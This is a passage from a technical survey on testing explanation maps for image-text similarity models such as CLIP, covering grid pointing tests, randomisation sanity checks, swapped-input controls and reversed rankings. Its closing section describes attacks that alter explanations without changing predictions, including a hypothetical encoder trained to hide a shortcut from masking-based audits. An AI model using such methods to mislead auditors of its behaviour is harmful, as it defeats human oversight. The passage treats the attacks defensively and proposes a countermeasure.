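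| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.3$ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The first four rows are puzzling because the formula uses only values for word–patch pairs, which first-order maps don't have. Baniecki and colleagues write that they treat the missing values as zero, which would make the score zero divided by zero. Their appendix shows the calculation only for pairwise maps.

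Judging by the scores, every word seems to have received a copy of the same image map. Suppose the map has only positive values and the caption names all four objects. Each patch is then matched to all four words, but only one match is correct, so the score is 0.25 whatever the map looks like. With three named objects the score can't exceed 1/3, and with two it can't exceed 1/2. GAME and Grad-ECLIP score 0.33 with three objects and about 0.44 with two, close to these limits.

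If the image map also has negative values, a negative patch is right for the three words that do not name its photograph. With $q$ for the share of relevance that is negative, the score is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{q}{2}$$

The Shapley values would reach 0.37 without linking any word to any object if 24% of their relevance were negative. On this reading, the first-order maps fail because of how the score is calculated. Baniecki and colleagues call the test a sanity check. For first-order maps, it confirms that a format with one value per patch cannot represent matches, but it does not show that the values are wrong.

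The same formula applies to pairwise maps. Randomly shuffling a map's entries gives an expected score of $1/4 + q/2$, which is 0.25 for a map without negative entries, 0.5 for a map with equal amounts of both signs, and 0.75 for a map with only negative entries. The published baseline of 0.25 is therefore too low for any method that produces negative values. FIxLIP and integrated Jacobians score above 0.8, so they clearly link words to the right photographs, but their margin over chance is smaller than it appears in the table and differs between methods. Shuffling each map and scoring it again would give every method its own baseline.

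A first-order method run once per word is a fairer baseline for the pairwise methods. When the caption names only one object, Grad-ECLIP scores 0.68, and each of the ten classes is that object in one combination. Four separate runs, one for each word, would therefore give a word-by-patch table that scores about 0.68 instead of 0.28. The four maps would explain the scores of four one-word captions, not the score of the full caption. But a pairwise method has to beat this baseline, and the gap is much smaller than the one in the last column.

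### Extending first-order maps to pairs

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* turns this idea into a method. It recomputes the image map of an existing first-order method for every subset of the caption's words, then assigns each word a share of each patch's relevance. The shares are Shapley values, which average the change a word causes over all the orders in which the words could be added.

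If a caption has the words "dog" and "ball", a patch that shows a dog might have a relevance of 0 with neither word, 6 with "dog" alone, 1 with "ball" alone and 5 with both. Adding "dog" raises the relevance by 6 if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 5. Adding "ball" changes the relevance by 1 or by −1, so its share is 0. The shares add up to 5, the patch's relevance with the full caption. A four-word caption has only 16 subsets, so the shares can be calculated exactly in about as much computing time as the first-order method takes.

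The paper repeats the grid test with other image classes and more encoders. The table shows the scores with four named objects. "Extended" means the version with Shapley shares.

| Method | CLIP (196 patches) | MetaCLIP-2, huge | SigLIP-2, large | SigLIP-2, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GAME, extended | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
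| Grad-ECLIP, extended | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| FIxLIP | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The first-order scores of exactly 0.25 are consistent with the calculation above. On each encoder, the better of the two extended versions matches or beats both dedicated pairwise methods, but the other version scores below at least one of them on three of the four encoders. Changing how the method removes words moved the CLIP scores by at most 0.05.

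An extended map explains how the first-order map responds to missing words, not how the encoder responds to them. If Grad-ECLIP overrates a patch, the extended entries divide that inflated score among the words. The paper nevertheless calls one of its extended methods the most faithful for SigLIP-2 based on the grid scores. A high score supports only the narrower claim that the method assigns words to the photographs people would choose.

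Integrated Jacobians does well on both CLIP-type encoders, scoring 0.92 on CLIP, but it is the worst pairwise method in the table for SigLIP-2. Its SigLIP-2 scores are roughly what a shuffled map with equal amounts of positive and negative relevance would get. SigLIP-2 has a different final stage, in which a learned query collects information from all patches, but the paper does not test whether this causes the low scores.

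### When the model changes and the method stays

These tests score the model and the map together. Moeller and colleagues tuned the LAION model on COCO for five epochs with the usual image-caption matching objective, which did not reward links between words and regions. The median energy on COCO rose from 49.4 to 71.1 and the accuracy from 63.3% to 83.2%. For a model trained on DataComp instead, the median energy rose from 38.5 to 72.4. The explanation method was integrated Jacobians throughout.

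Moeller and colleagues interpret the change as an improvement in the model. Before tuning, the map for one photograph did not highlight a clock mentioned in the caption, and another gave a surfboard negative relevance. After tuning, the maps highlighted both. They conclude that the original model had not learned a solid link between some words and the things they name. This is plausible, but the result would look the same if the model had always used the clock and integrated Jacobians had captured that use badly until tuning changed the hidden layers.

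Baniecki and colleagues conclude that SigLIP-2 can be explained more faithfully than CLIP because, with four objects, FIxLIP's maps score 0.89 on the small SigLIP-2 model and 0.85 on the CLIP model of the same size. They take a higher score to mean a better explanation, whereas the other group takes the same kind of score to mean a better model. Neither group reported a measurement that would distinguish between these interpretations.

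A faithful map should sometimes differ from the matches people mark. In Eberle and colleagues' sports videos, for example, BiLRP highlighted the corner flag behind a football player. An annotator asked to mark the match would draw a box around the player, so the flag would count as an error. If VGG-16 does use the flag, the map is right and the annotator's guess about the model is wrong. The map is wrong only if VGG-16 does not use the flag, but the pointing score is the same in both cases.

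In the garbage truck example, a box around the truck would probably leave out the logo that the map for CLIP highlighted, so the pointing game would rank this map below those for SimCLR and BarlowTwins. But the experiment with inserted logos supports the map for CLIP.

Such cases may be common. For each of three models, Moeller and colleagues sorted by hand the objects in COCO with an energy below 0.2, about 200 image–caption pairs. About half were what they call visually correlated scenes, such as baseball courts, bathrooms and offices. The rest involved relevance that spilled over the edge of a box, objects that were covered or only partly visible, objects confused with others, or unusual scenes.

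They take the correlated scenes as evidence of a weakness in CLIP, which may have trouble distinguishing things that usually appear together. A model trained on web captions could well learn that a tennis court is good evidence for the word "racket". A faithful map would then put relevance on the court and fail the test. A map that smeared relevance over neighbouring patches would also fail.

The averages for single classes have the same ambiguity. For the untuned LAION model, they range from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. A snowboard usually appears with a slope and a rider, so the model may rely on those instead. A snowboard also covers few patches, so even an uninformative map would have low energy.

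Measuring pair effects would settle many of these cases. For the racket, a tester could mask the racket, the court or neither, and keep or remove the word "racket" in the caption. This takes five encoder runs, three for the image and two for the caption. The tester can then calculate the word's pair effect with each region from the six resulting scores. If the effect is larger with the court than with the racket, the map correctly highlights the court. Each model has roughly 100 such cases, so checking them all would take about 500 runs per model.

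### Comparing methods on one model

The usual defence of this test is that researchers compare several methods on the same encoder. Integrated Jacobians and Interaction-CAM both explained the same OpenAI model, so the model cannot account for the gap between 79.0% and 54.6%. But the defence also assumes that a better score means a more faithful map, which is true only up to a point.

Suppose CLIP relies on the named object for 70% of the objects in the test and on the surroundings for the rest. A perfectly faithful map would then have an accuracy of about 70%. A method that scored 55% could be improved, but one that scored 85% would be marking objects that the encoder does not use. An object detector could score close to 100% for every encoder without using CLIP at all. Nobody knows the right figure for the OpenAI model, so the test can't show whether 79.0% is too low, too high or correct.

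The deletion results on the tuned LAION model don't depend on the boxes, but they support only the patch totals of integrated Jacobians. The evidence for the match between a particular word and a particular patch comes from the pointing game.

The object detector also has information that the methods in the comparison lack. Integrated Jacobians uses only the two encoders and their inputs, not the boxes, so if it links "dog" to the dog and "ball" to the ball, that information must have come from the encoders. Results on photographs with two named objects support this, with positive relevance for 97.1% of the matched pairs and negative relevance for 65.6% of the mismatched ones.

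The two figures are more informative together, because a map with only positive values would score 100% on matched objects and 0% on mismatched ones. A first-order map copied to every word would do no better, since it would give the dog's region the same sign for "dog" and "ball". Integrated Jacobians reverses the sign between the two words in most cases, so its map reflects a real distinction that the encoder makes between the objects.

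The similarity score may not depend much on that distinction. An encoder can represent the dog's position in its hidden layers but lose most of that information when it combines the patches into a single vector. A map could then show links that are present in the encoder but contribute little to the score. ITSM is the most prone to this problem because it leaves out the combining step.

The third of mismatched cases with positive values is also hard to judge. Moeller and colleagues often found positive values between a word and the wrong object in scenes such as kitchens and tennis courts. If the encoder treats a sink as evidence for the word "oven", a positive value is correct. Counting negative values as successes assumes that the encoder should not use the sink as evidence.

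The grid test answers the objection better than the boxes do, because all the positive relevance in the matching photograph counts as right, including relevance on the background. If CLIP recognises a tractor by the field around it, a faithful map is not penalised, since the field is in the same photograph. The four photographs are unrelated, so evidence for "tractor" should come almost entirely from one of them, which makes this close to a test where the model's reasons are known.

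Some exceptions remain. One combination contains both a cat and a husky, and an encoder may well give the husky a slight similarity to "cat". A faithful map would then show a small positive value on the husky and score lower. The layers of a transformer also pass information between photographs, so a map of a late layer may correctly place relevance where the information has ended up, even if that is in a different photograph.

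For SigLIP-2, FIxLIP and the extended first-order methods score between 0.80 and 0.91 on the two versions, although they work in very different ways. The encoder must therefore be able to tell the objects apart, so the scores of 0.46 and 0.48 for integrated Jacobians probably reflect a failure of the method, not the model. If all the methods had scored 0.5, the tester would not know whether the model or the maps had failed.

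A tester could also use the grid without human judgement. There are 16 ways to keep or mask the four photographs and 16 ways to keep or mask the four words, so 32 encoder runs give the scores for all 256 combinations. From these, the tester can compute the exact Banzhaf or Shapley interaction between each word and each photograph, and compare it with the sum of the map's entries for that pair, provided the tester uses the same averaging rule as the method. The husky would no longer be a problem, because the measurement would include any similarity CLIP assigns between it and "cat". To avoid grey areas in the image, the tester could replace a photograph with one of an unrelated object, although this would measure the effect of swapping the photograph, not removing it.

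Even on a single model, explanation methods that differ in how well they agree with people can have similar effects on the score. The pointing game would probably have clearly separated SBSM from SAM in Hamilton and colleagues' object test on ResNet50, but the encoder's score did not.

### Maps and human gaze

For some purposes, agreement with people is the goal. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, published in August 2026, uses integrated Jacobians to reproduce an experiment that Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide published in 1999. Participants looked at a scene with a boy, a cake and several toys while they listened to a sentence. When they heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before anyone had mentioned it. They did not favour the cake when they heard "the boy will move", because the boy could move any of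 the objects.

The researchers used the original 18 scenes and four versions of CLIP. They computed a map for the complete sentence and the scene, then added up its entries word by word to follow the sentence as a listener hears it. They set negative totals to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. The target's preference is its share of the relevance minus the average share of the other objects.

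Before the sentence named the target, a verb such as "eat" raised this preference by 0.23 to 0.32 compared with a verb such as "move", and the effect was statistically significant for each of the four models. Once the sentence named the target, the difference averaged only 0.03 and was no longer significant. A control that compared only the text vectors of the sentence and the object names showed a weak trend in the same direction. The maps thus reproduce the pattern of the 1999 experiment, but the researchers did not measure how closely the maps match recorded eye movements.

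The result depends on the treatment of negative values. The researchers tried four ways to rescale the maps.

| Treatment of the map | Models with a significant effect before the noun |
|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | 4 of 4 |
| Shift all values so that the lowest is zero | 3 of 4 |
| Softmax, which turns the values into positive shares | 2 of 4 |
| Leave the values as they are | 0 of 4 |

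They conclude that negative relevance is unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task. Moeller and colleagues take the same negative values as a sign that CLIP penalises mismatches, although the two papers share an author, Sebastian Padó. Both views can hold if CLIP does penalise mismatches but where people look does not reflect this. In that case, the treatment of negative values that agrees best with people removes a real part of the model's behaviour.

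The researchers also left out a fifth model because its maps gave the target negative relevance as soon as the verb appeared. They suspect a fault in the model or in their procedure and leave the question for later work. Excluding the model is reasonable in a study of gaze, but in a test of faithfulness it would discard the kind of case that needs an explanation.

The procedure also has a weakness that affects the claim about anticipation. CLIP's text encoder processes each word using only the words before it, and the researchers rely on this to keep "cake" from influencing "eat". But the similarity score comes from one vector for the whole sentence, and integrated Jacobians follows the derivatives from that vector back to each word, so the derivatives for "eat" can depend on "cake". Computing a separate map for each unfinished sentence, such as "the boy will eat", would rule this out.

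The researchers chose a model, a scaling and a way of adding up patches that together reproduce human behaviour, and they list this selection as a requirement of their approach. If an encoder relied on a logo or a hospital label, choosing an explanation method in the same way, by keeping whichever one best matched the annotators' boxes, would favour methods that failed to show this.

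## Random weights, random rankings and swapped inputs

A map can agree with people and still have nothing to do with the model. An edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in an image, uses no trained network, yet its output closely resembles some first-order maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, take this as a warning against judging maps by eye. They propose a control instead: destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. (Julius Adebayo also led the later study of planted signals in classifiers.)

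### The randomisation check

The tester replaces the weights in the output layer of a trained classifier with random numbers, recomputes the map and compares it with the original. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. In a second version, the tester randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in the others. Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and on small networks that classify digits and clothing.

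Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once when the values kept their signs, but it stayed high for absolute values, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Integrated gradients multiplies a derivative by the input, so the input's shape survives even when the derivative is random.

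A related check randomises the training data. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they exceeded 95% training accuracy, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. For a similarity model, the equivalent is to shuffle the captions among the images before training. This takes a full training run, so randomising the weights is more practical for large encoders.

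### Why a faithful map may change little

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation check contradicts deletion tests. When they blurred the most relevant regions of ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat integrated gradients. On the randomisation check, integrated gradients beat those methods.

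First, noise can help a method pass this check. A common measure of change is SSIM, an index of how alike two images look. Two unrelated noise patterns score close to zero, so a method that returned new random numbers every time would pass easily. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which helps them here.

The second is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change above them can make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should keep showing nothing there. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that when two equally large groups of neurons feed a randomly weighted neuron and one group is at least ten times as active, the weaker group contributes more with a probability of only about 3%. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve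 even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated with the originals and the LRP map barely changed.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but not which of two passing methods is better. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a paper on a game-theoretic attribution method, follows part of their advice by leaving out SSIM, but still randomises layer by layer. Results also depend on the setup. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on specially built tasks, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that some methods behave differently depending on how the tester draws the random weights.

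Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two repaired versions. The smooth version averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before the comparison, and it randomises from the bottom up. This made gradient methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap between methods in SSIM from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. The efficient version compares only the intact network with a fully random one, by the relative rise in the map's complexity:

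$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is high when the values spread evenly over many bins. A faithful map should become more complex when the network is randomized, so $q$ should be positive.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the three versions from 0 to 1. In all 16 settings at least one repaired version beat the original, often narrowly, but no version scored above 0.74. Every explanation method they tested changed to some degree, including guided backpropagation, so all of them pass if the check is treated as a yes-or-no test.

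The histogram in the efficient version records how often each value occurs in a pairwise map but not where, so shuffling all the cells leaves $q$ the same. If a random encoder kept the values and only moved the links, the check would not detect the change.

### Two encoders to randomise

Searches of arXiv found the weight-randomisation check applied to classifiers and, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), to object detectors, but not to pairwise maps. With a similarity model, unlike a classifier, the tester must choose whether to randomise one encoder or both, and whether to keep or redraw the final projection into the shared space.

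| Weights redrawn | Effect on the score | What a faithful map should do |
|---|---|---|
| Final projection shared by both inputs | Changes little | Change little |
| CLIP's two final projections, drawn separately | Image and text no longer match | Lose its links, though strongly activated parts may stay prominent |
| One whole encoder | Image and text no longer match | Lose its links, though prominent parts of the other input may remain |
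| Both encoders, drawn separately | Image and text no longer match | Keep only what the inputs and the architecture impose |
| Siamese encoder, same random weights for both inputs | Can stay high for near-identical inputs | Possibly still link identical parts |

The check normally begins with the final projection (first row), but a map that stays the same at this stage has not failed. A random projection roughly preserves dot products when both inputs pass through it. Eberle and colleagues rely on this when they project VGG-16's features to 100 random dimensions. With that many dimensions, the dot product of two vectors of length 1 typically shifts by 0.10 to 0.14.

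The last row affects the choice of test pairs. Two copies of a photograph get the same vector from any encoder, random or trained. A better pair is the two captions, one describing a hot dog and the other a sausage in a bun, because only a trained encoder would link those words. If the method still links them when every weight is random, it did not get the link from the model.

The comparison should cover the whole matrix as well as the totals. Suppose the tester redraws the caption encoder's weights in the dog-and-ball example, and they happen to swap the two words' vectors. "Dog" becomes (0, 1) and "ball" becomes (2, 0).

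| | dog region | ball region | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "ball" | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| total | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Every link has changed, and the cells correlate with the original ones at −0.72. But the region totals are still 12 and 5, because they depend on the caption only through its complete vector, which is still (2, 1). A tester who compared only heatmaps over the image would wrongly conclude that the method ignores the caption encoder.

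The "saliency" map of Eberle and colleagues, $(x_i x'_j)^2$, is a baseline from the digit test. It contains no weights, so it is identical at every stage and has to fail here. A tester can include it to confirm that the procedure catches a method that ignores the model. The tester can also include a map of fresh random noise to see how easily the procedure passes a map that contains no information.

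Multiplying by the inputs makes absolute values even more misleading for pairs than for single images. Suppose half of each of two X-rays is black, and integrated Jacobians are computed at the pixels with a black reference. Every cell that involves a black pixel is zero, so three quarters of the map is zero whatever the weights. If the other cells take unrelated random values before and after randomisation, the rank correlation of the absolute values is still 0.97, compared with 0.86 for a first-order map of one such image. With signs kept, and positive and negative values equally likely, both correlations are about zero.

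Results for first-order methods suggest how pairwise maps might respond to random weights. BiLRP maps may keep much of their structure, since *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps of VGG-16 still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of layers were randomized. FIxLIP should pass the test because it learns from masked scores, and *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods of this kind reliably passed on four networks. The totals of integrated Jacobians should change in sign but not in outline, as integrated gradients do.

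None of these outcomes would show how much a map should change, but the tester can find out by measuring the pair effects at each stage. A map that changes when, and only when, the pair effects change meets the objection of Binder and colleagues. Passing the check alone means little because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

### Controls that need two inputs

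The simplest control for a similarity model is to keep one input and replace the other with something unrelated. The relevance in the first input should then shift. In the dog-and-ball example, "dog" should rank first in the caption when the image shows both objects, and "ball" when it shows only a ball. A method that still ranks "dog" first for the ball image is explaining the caption's own vector, not its match with the image. The saliency baseline fails this control too, because its row totals are proportional to $x_i^2$ whatever the partner is. Unchanged relevance doesn't indicate a fault if the new partner's vector points in nearly the same direction as the old one, or if one part supplies almost all of the first input's vector.

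Some first-order methods for CLIP depend by design on both inputs in the pair. For example, the method in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) searches for the features of one input that best predict the other's embedding. The swapped-input control is still worth running on such methods, because a dependence that is strong in the formula may be weak in practice.

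The input-swap test applies only to Siamese models, such as those of Möller and colleagues. These models' scores do not depend on input order, so swapping the inputs should transpose the explanation map. The formulas for Integrated Jacobians, BiLRP and Hessian × Product guarantee this. If one of these methods fails the test, the likely cause is a mistake in the code, such as rescaling each row separately or using a different reference for each input.

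Methods that fit a function to randomly masked inputs will not give exactly the same map when the inputs are swapped and the result is transposed. This mismatch is harmless, and it is useful as a measure of sampling noise. If the original map and the transposed map of the swapped pair correlate at 0.8, each should correlate at about 0.89 with the map that unlimited sampling would give, provided the errors in the two runs are independent and about equally large. The control does not apply to CLIP or to search models that treat queries and documents differently.

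Comparing an input with itself sounds like a strict test, since each part has an exact copy to match. Eberle and colleagues show one such case, in which BiLRP marked the eyes, nose and ears of an animal. But any method whose entries are dot products of one vector per part must put its strongest entry on the diagonal, where each part meets its own copy. The reason is the inequality

$$|R_{ij}| \le \sqrt{R_{ii}\,R_{jj}}$$

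This holds for BiLRP, Hessian × Product, integrated Jacobians, ITSM and even the saliency baseline, including when the weights are random. So a matrix whose strongest entry is off the diagonal, or that has a negative entry on the diagonal, points to an error in the calculation, but passing this check is not evidence of faithfulness.

A part may also match a different part more strongly than its own copy. In the invented image, the dog region is (6, 0) and the ball region is (2, 1). The ball region scores 5 with itself and 12 with the dog region because the encoder has stored some information about the dog there, and the map should show this. In cosine models, two identical inputs already have the highest possible score, so small changes have no first-order effect and a plain gradient map is blank, which is also harmless.

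The fourth control shuffles the links while keeping the row and column totals. The tester picks two rows and two columns at random, adds an amount to two opposite corners of the rectangle they form, subtracts it from the other two, and repeats this many times. The shuffled map goes through the same tests as the original. If it scores just as well, the test has measured only the totals, which is a fault of the test, not the map. This always happens with one-sided deletion. In a joint test, a tie may also mean that the pair has one dominant part on each side, so the totals allow few other matches. For FIxLIP, the tester should shuffle only the word–patch entries and leave the single-part values in place.

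### Random and reversed rankings

A deletion score has little meaning until the tester knows what other rankings of the same input would score. The usual reference is a random ranking, but one random draw is unreliable and many draws are expensive. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), compare each explanation with its own reverse instead. The most relevant part receives the smallest value, the second most relevant the second smallest, and so on. The result is a quality gap,

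$$\text{gap} = q(e) - q(e^{\text{inv}})$$

where $q$ is any quality score. A gap near zero means that the ranking is about average, and a negative gap means that it is worse than average. The calculation needs two runs of the quality test, as a comparison with one random ranking does.

To check the idea, they enumerated every possible ranking for two small data tables, one with 10 variables (3,628,800 rankings) and one with 9. For the 10-variable table, the gap put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original score. Matching this level of agreement with random rankings took more than six draws per explanation. Their framework is for classifiers, and applying it to pairwise maps takes some care in choosing what to reverse.

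Reversing the ranking of the cells in the dog-and-ball map gives the same table as exchanging the word vectors. The word totals swap places, but the region totals remain 12 and 5, so a one-sided test on the image would find no gap between even a perfect map and its reverse. Changing the sign of every entry avoids this, because it reverses the ranking of the cells and of both sets of totals. The area that Baniecki and colleagues report already compares the map with its own reverse, because changing the map's signs exchanges its highest- and lowest-scoring sets.

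Published one-sided results also allow this comparison. Inserting parts from most to least relevant produces the same masked inputs as deleting them from least to most relevant, as long as the filler is the same. The insertion area minus the deletion area is therefore the gap between deleting the least relevant parts first and deleting the most relevant parts first. In Moeller and colleagues' image results on the tuned CLIP model, this gap is 47.4 for integrated Jacobians, 3.1 for InteractionLIME, 0.1 for random order and −32.3 for the output-layer version of ITSM. Noise would give a gap near zero, so the ITSM map is far from noise. Reversing its patch ranking would change the gap to 32.3, second only to integrated Jacobians.

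### Attacks on the explanation

The controls so far use ordinary inputs or random weights. An attacker can instead search for a small change to the input that changes the explanation but not the prediction. Babadi and Karimipour (2026) do this to CLIP in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*. Their attack, X-Shift, changes a limited number of pixels to move the patch embeddings towards a chosen wrong text, while a separate term in the objective keeps CLIP's predicted label the same. In one example, the label stays "bench" while the heatmap moves to the ground.

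They measure how far the most highlighted patches before and after the attack overlap, where 1 means no change.

| Images | CLIP version | Cosine of image vectors before and after | Overlap of highlighted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 49 patches | 0.807 | 0.450 |
| ImageNet | large | 0.948 | 0.551 |
| COCO | 49 patches | 0.953 | 0.556 |
| Flickr30k | 49 patches | 0.974 | 0.867 |

The largest change in any label's probability was 0.004. But a similarity model returns a score rather than a label, and a cosine of 0.807 means the image's vector turned by 36 degrees. The attack could therefore change search results noticeably even though the label stayed the same. On Flickr30k the heatmaps changed much less.

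The attacked maps show the cosine similarity between each image patch and one text. Like ITSM, they leave out the step in which CLIP combines the patches into the vector it compares with the text, so an attacker can change the patch embeddings while keeping that vector roughly the same. X-Shift does not target maps of word–patch pairs. Babadi and Karimipour write that earlier attacks mostly targeted image classifiers.

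An attack on a pairwise map could be harder to notice, because the attacker has two inputs to alter and can change which parts are linked without changing the totals. A changed link counts against the method only if the measured pair effects stayed the same. Suppose altered pixels make the encoder swap the vectors of the two regions, so that the ball region now has (6, 0) and the dog region has (2, 1). The image vector is still (8, 1), so every caption keeps its score. The map will now link "dog" mainly to the ball region, and this is correct, because masking that region now removes most of the evidence for the word.

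Attackers can also change the model. Babadi and Karimipour cite earlier work in which a wrapper around a classifier controlled what LIME and SHAP reported. Like LIME and SHAP, InteractionLIME and FIxLIP learn from masked inputs, so a model provider who wanted to hide a shortcut could train an encoder to ignore the logo whenever it sees grey patches. Deletion tests with the same grey patches would confirm the false map. An auditor who suspects this can replace the logo with part of another photograph, so the encoder has no grey patch to recognise.
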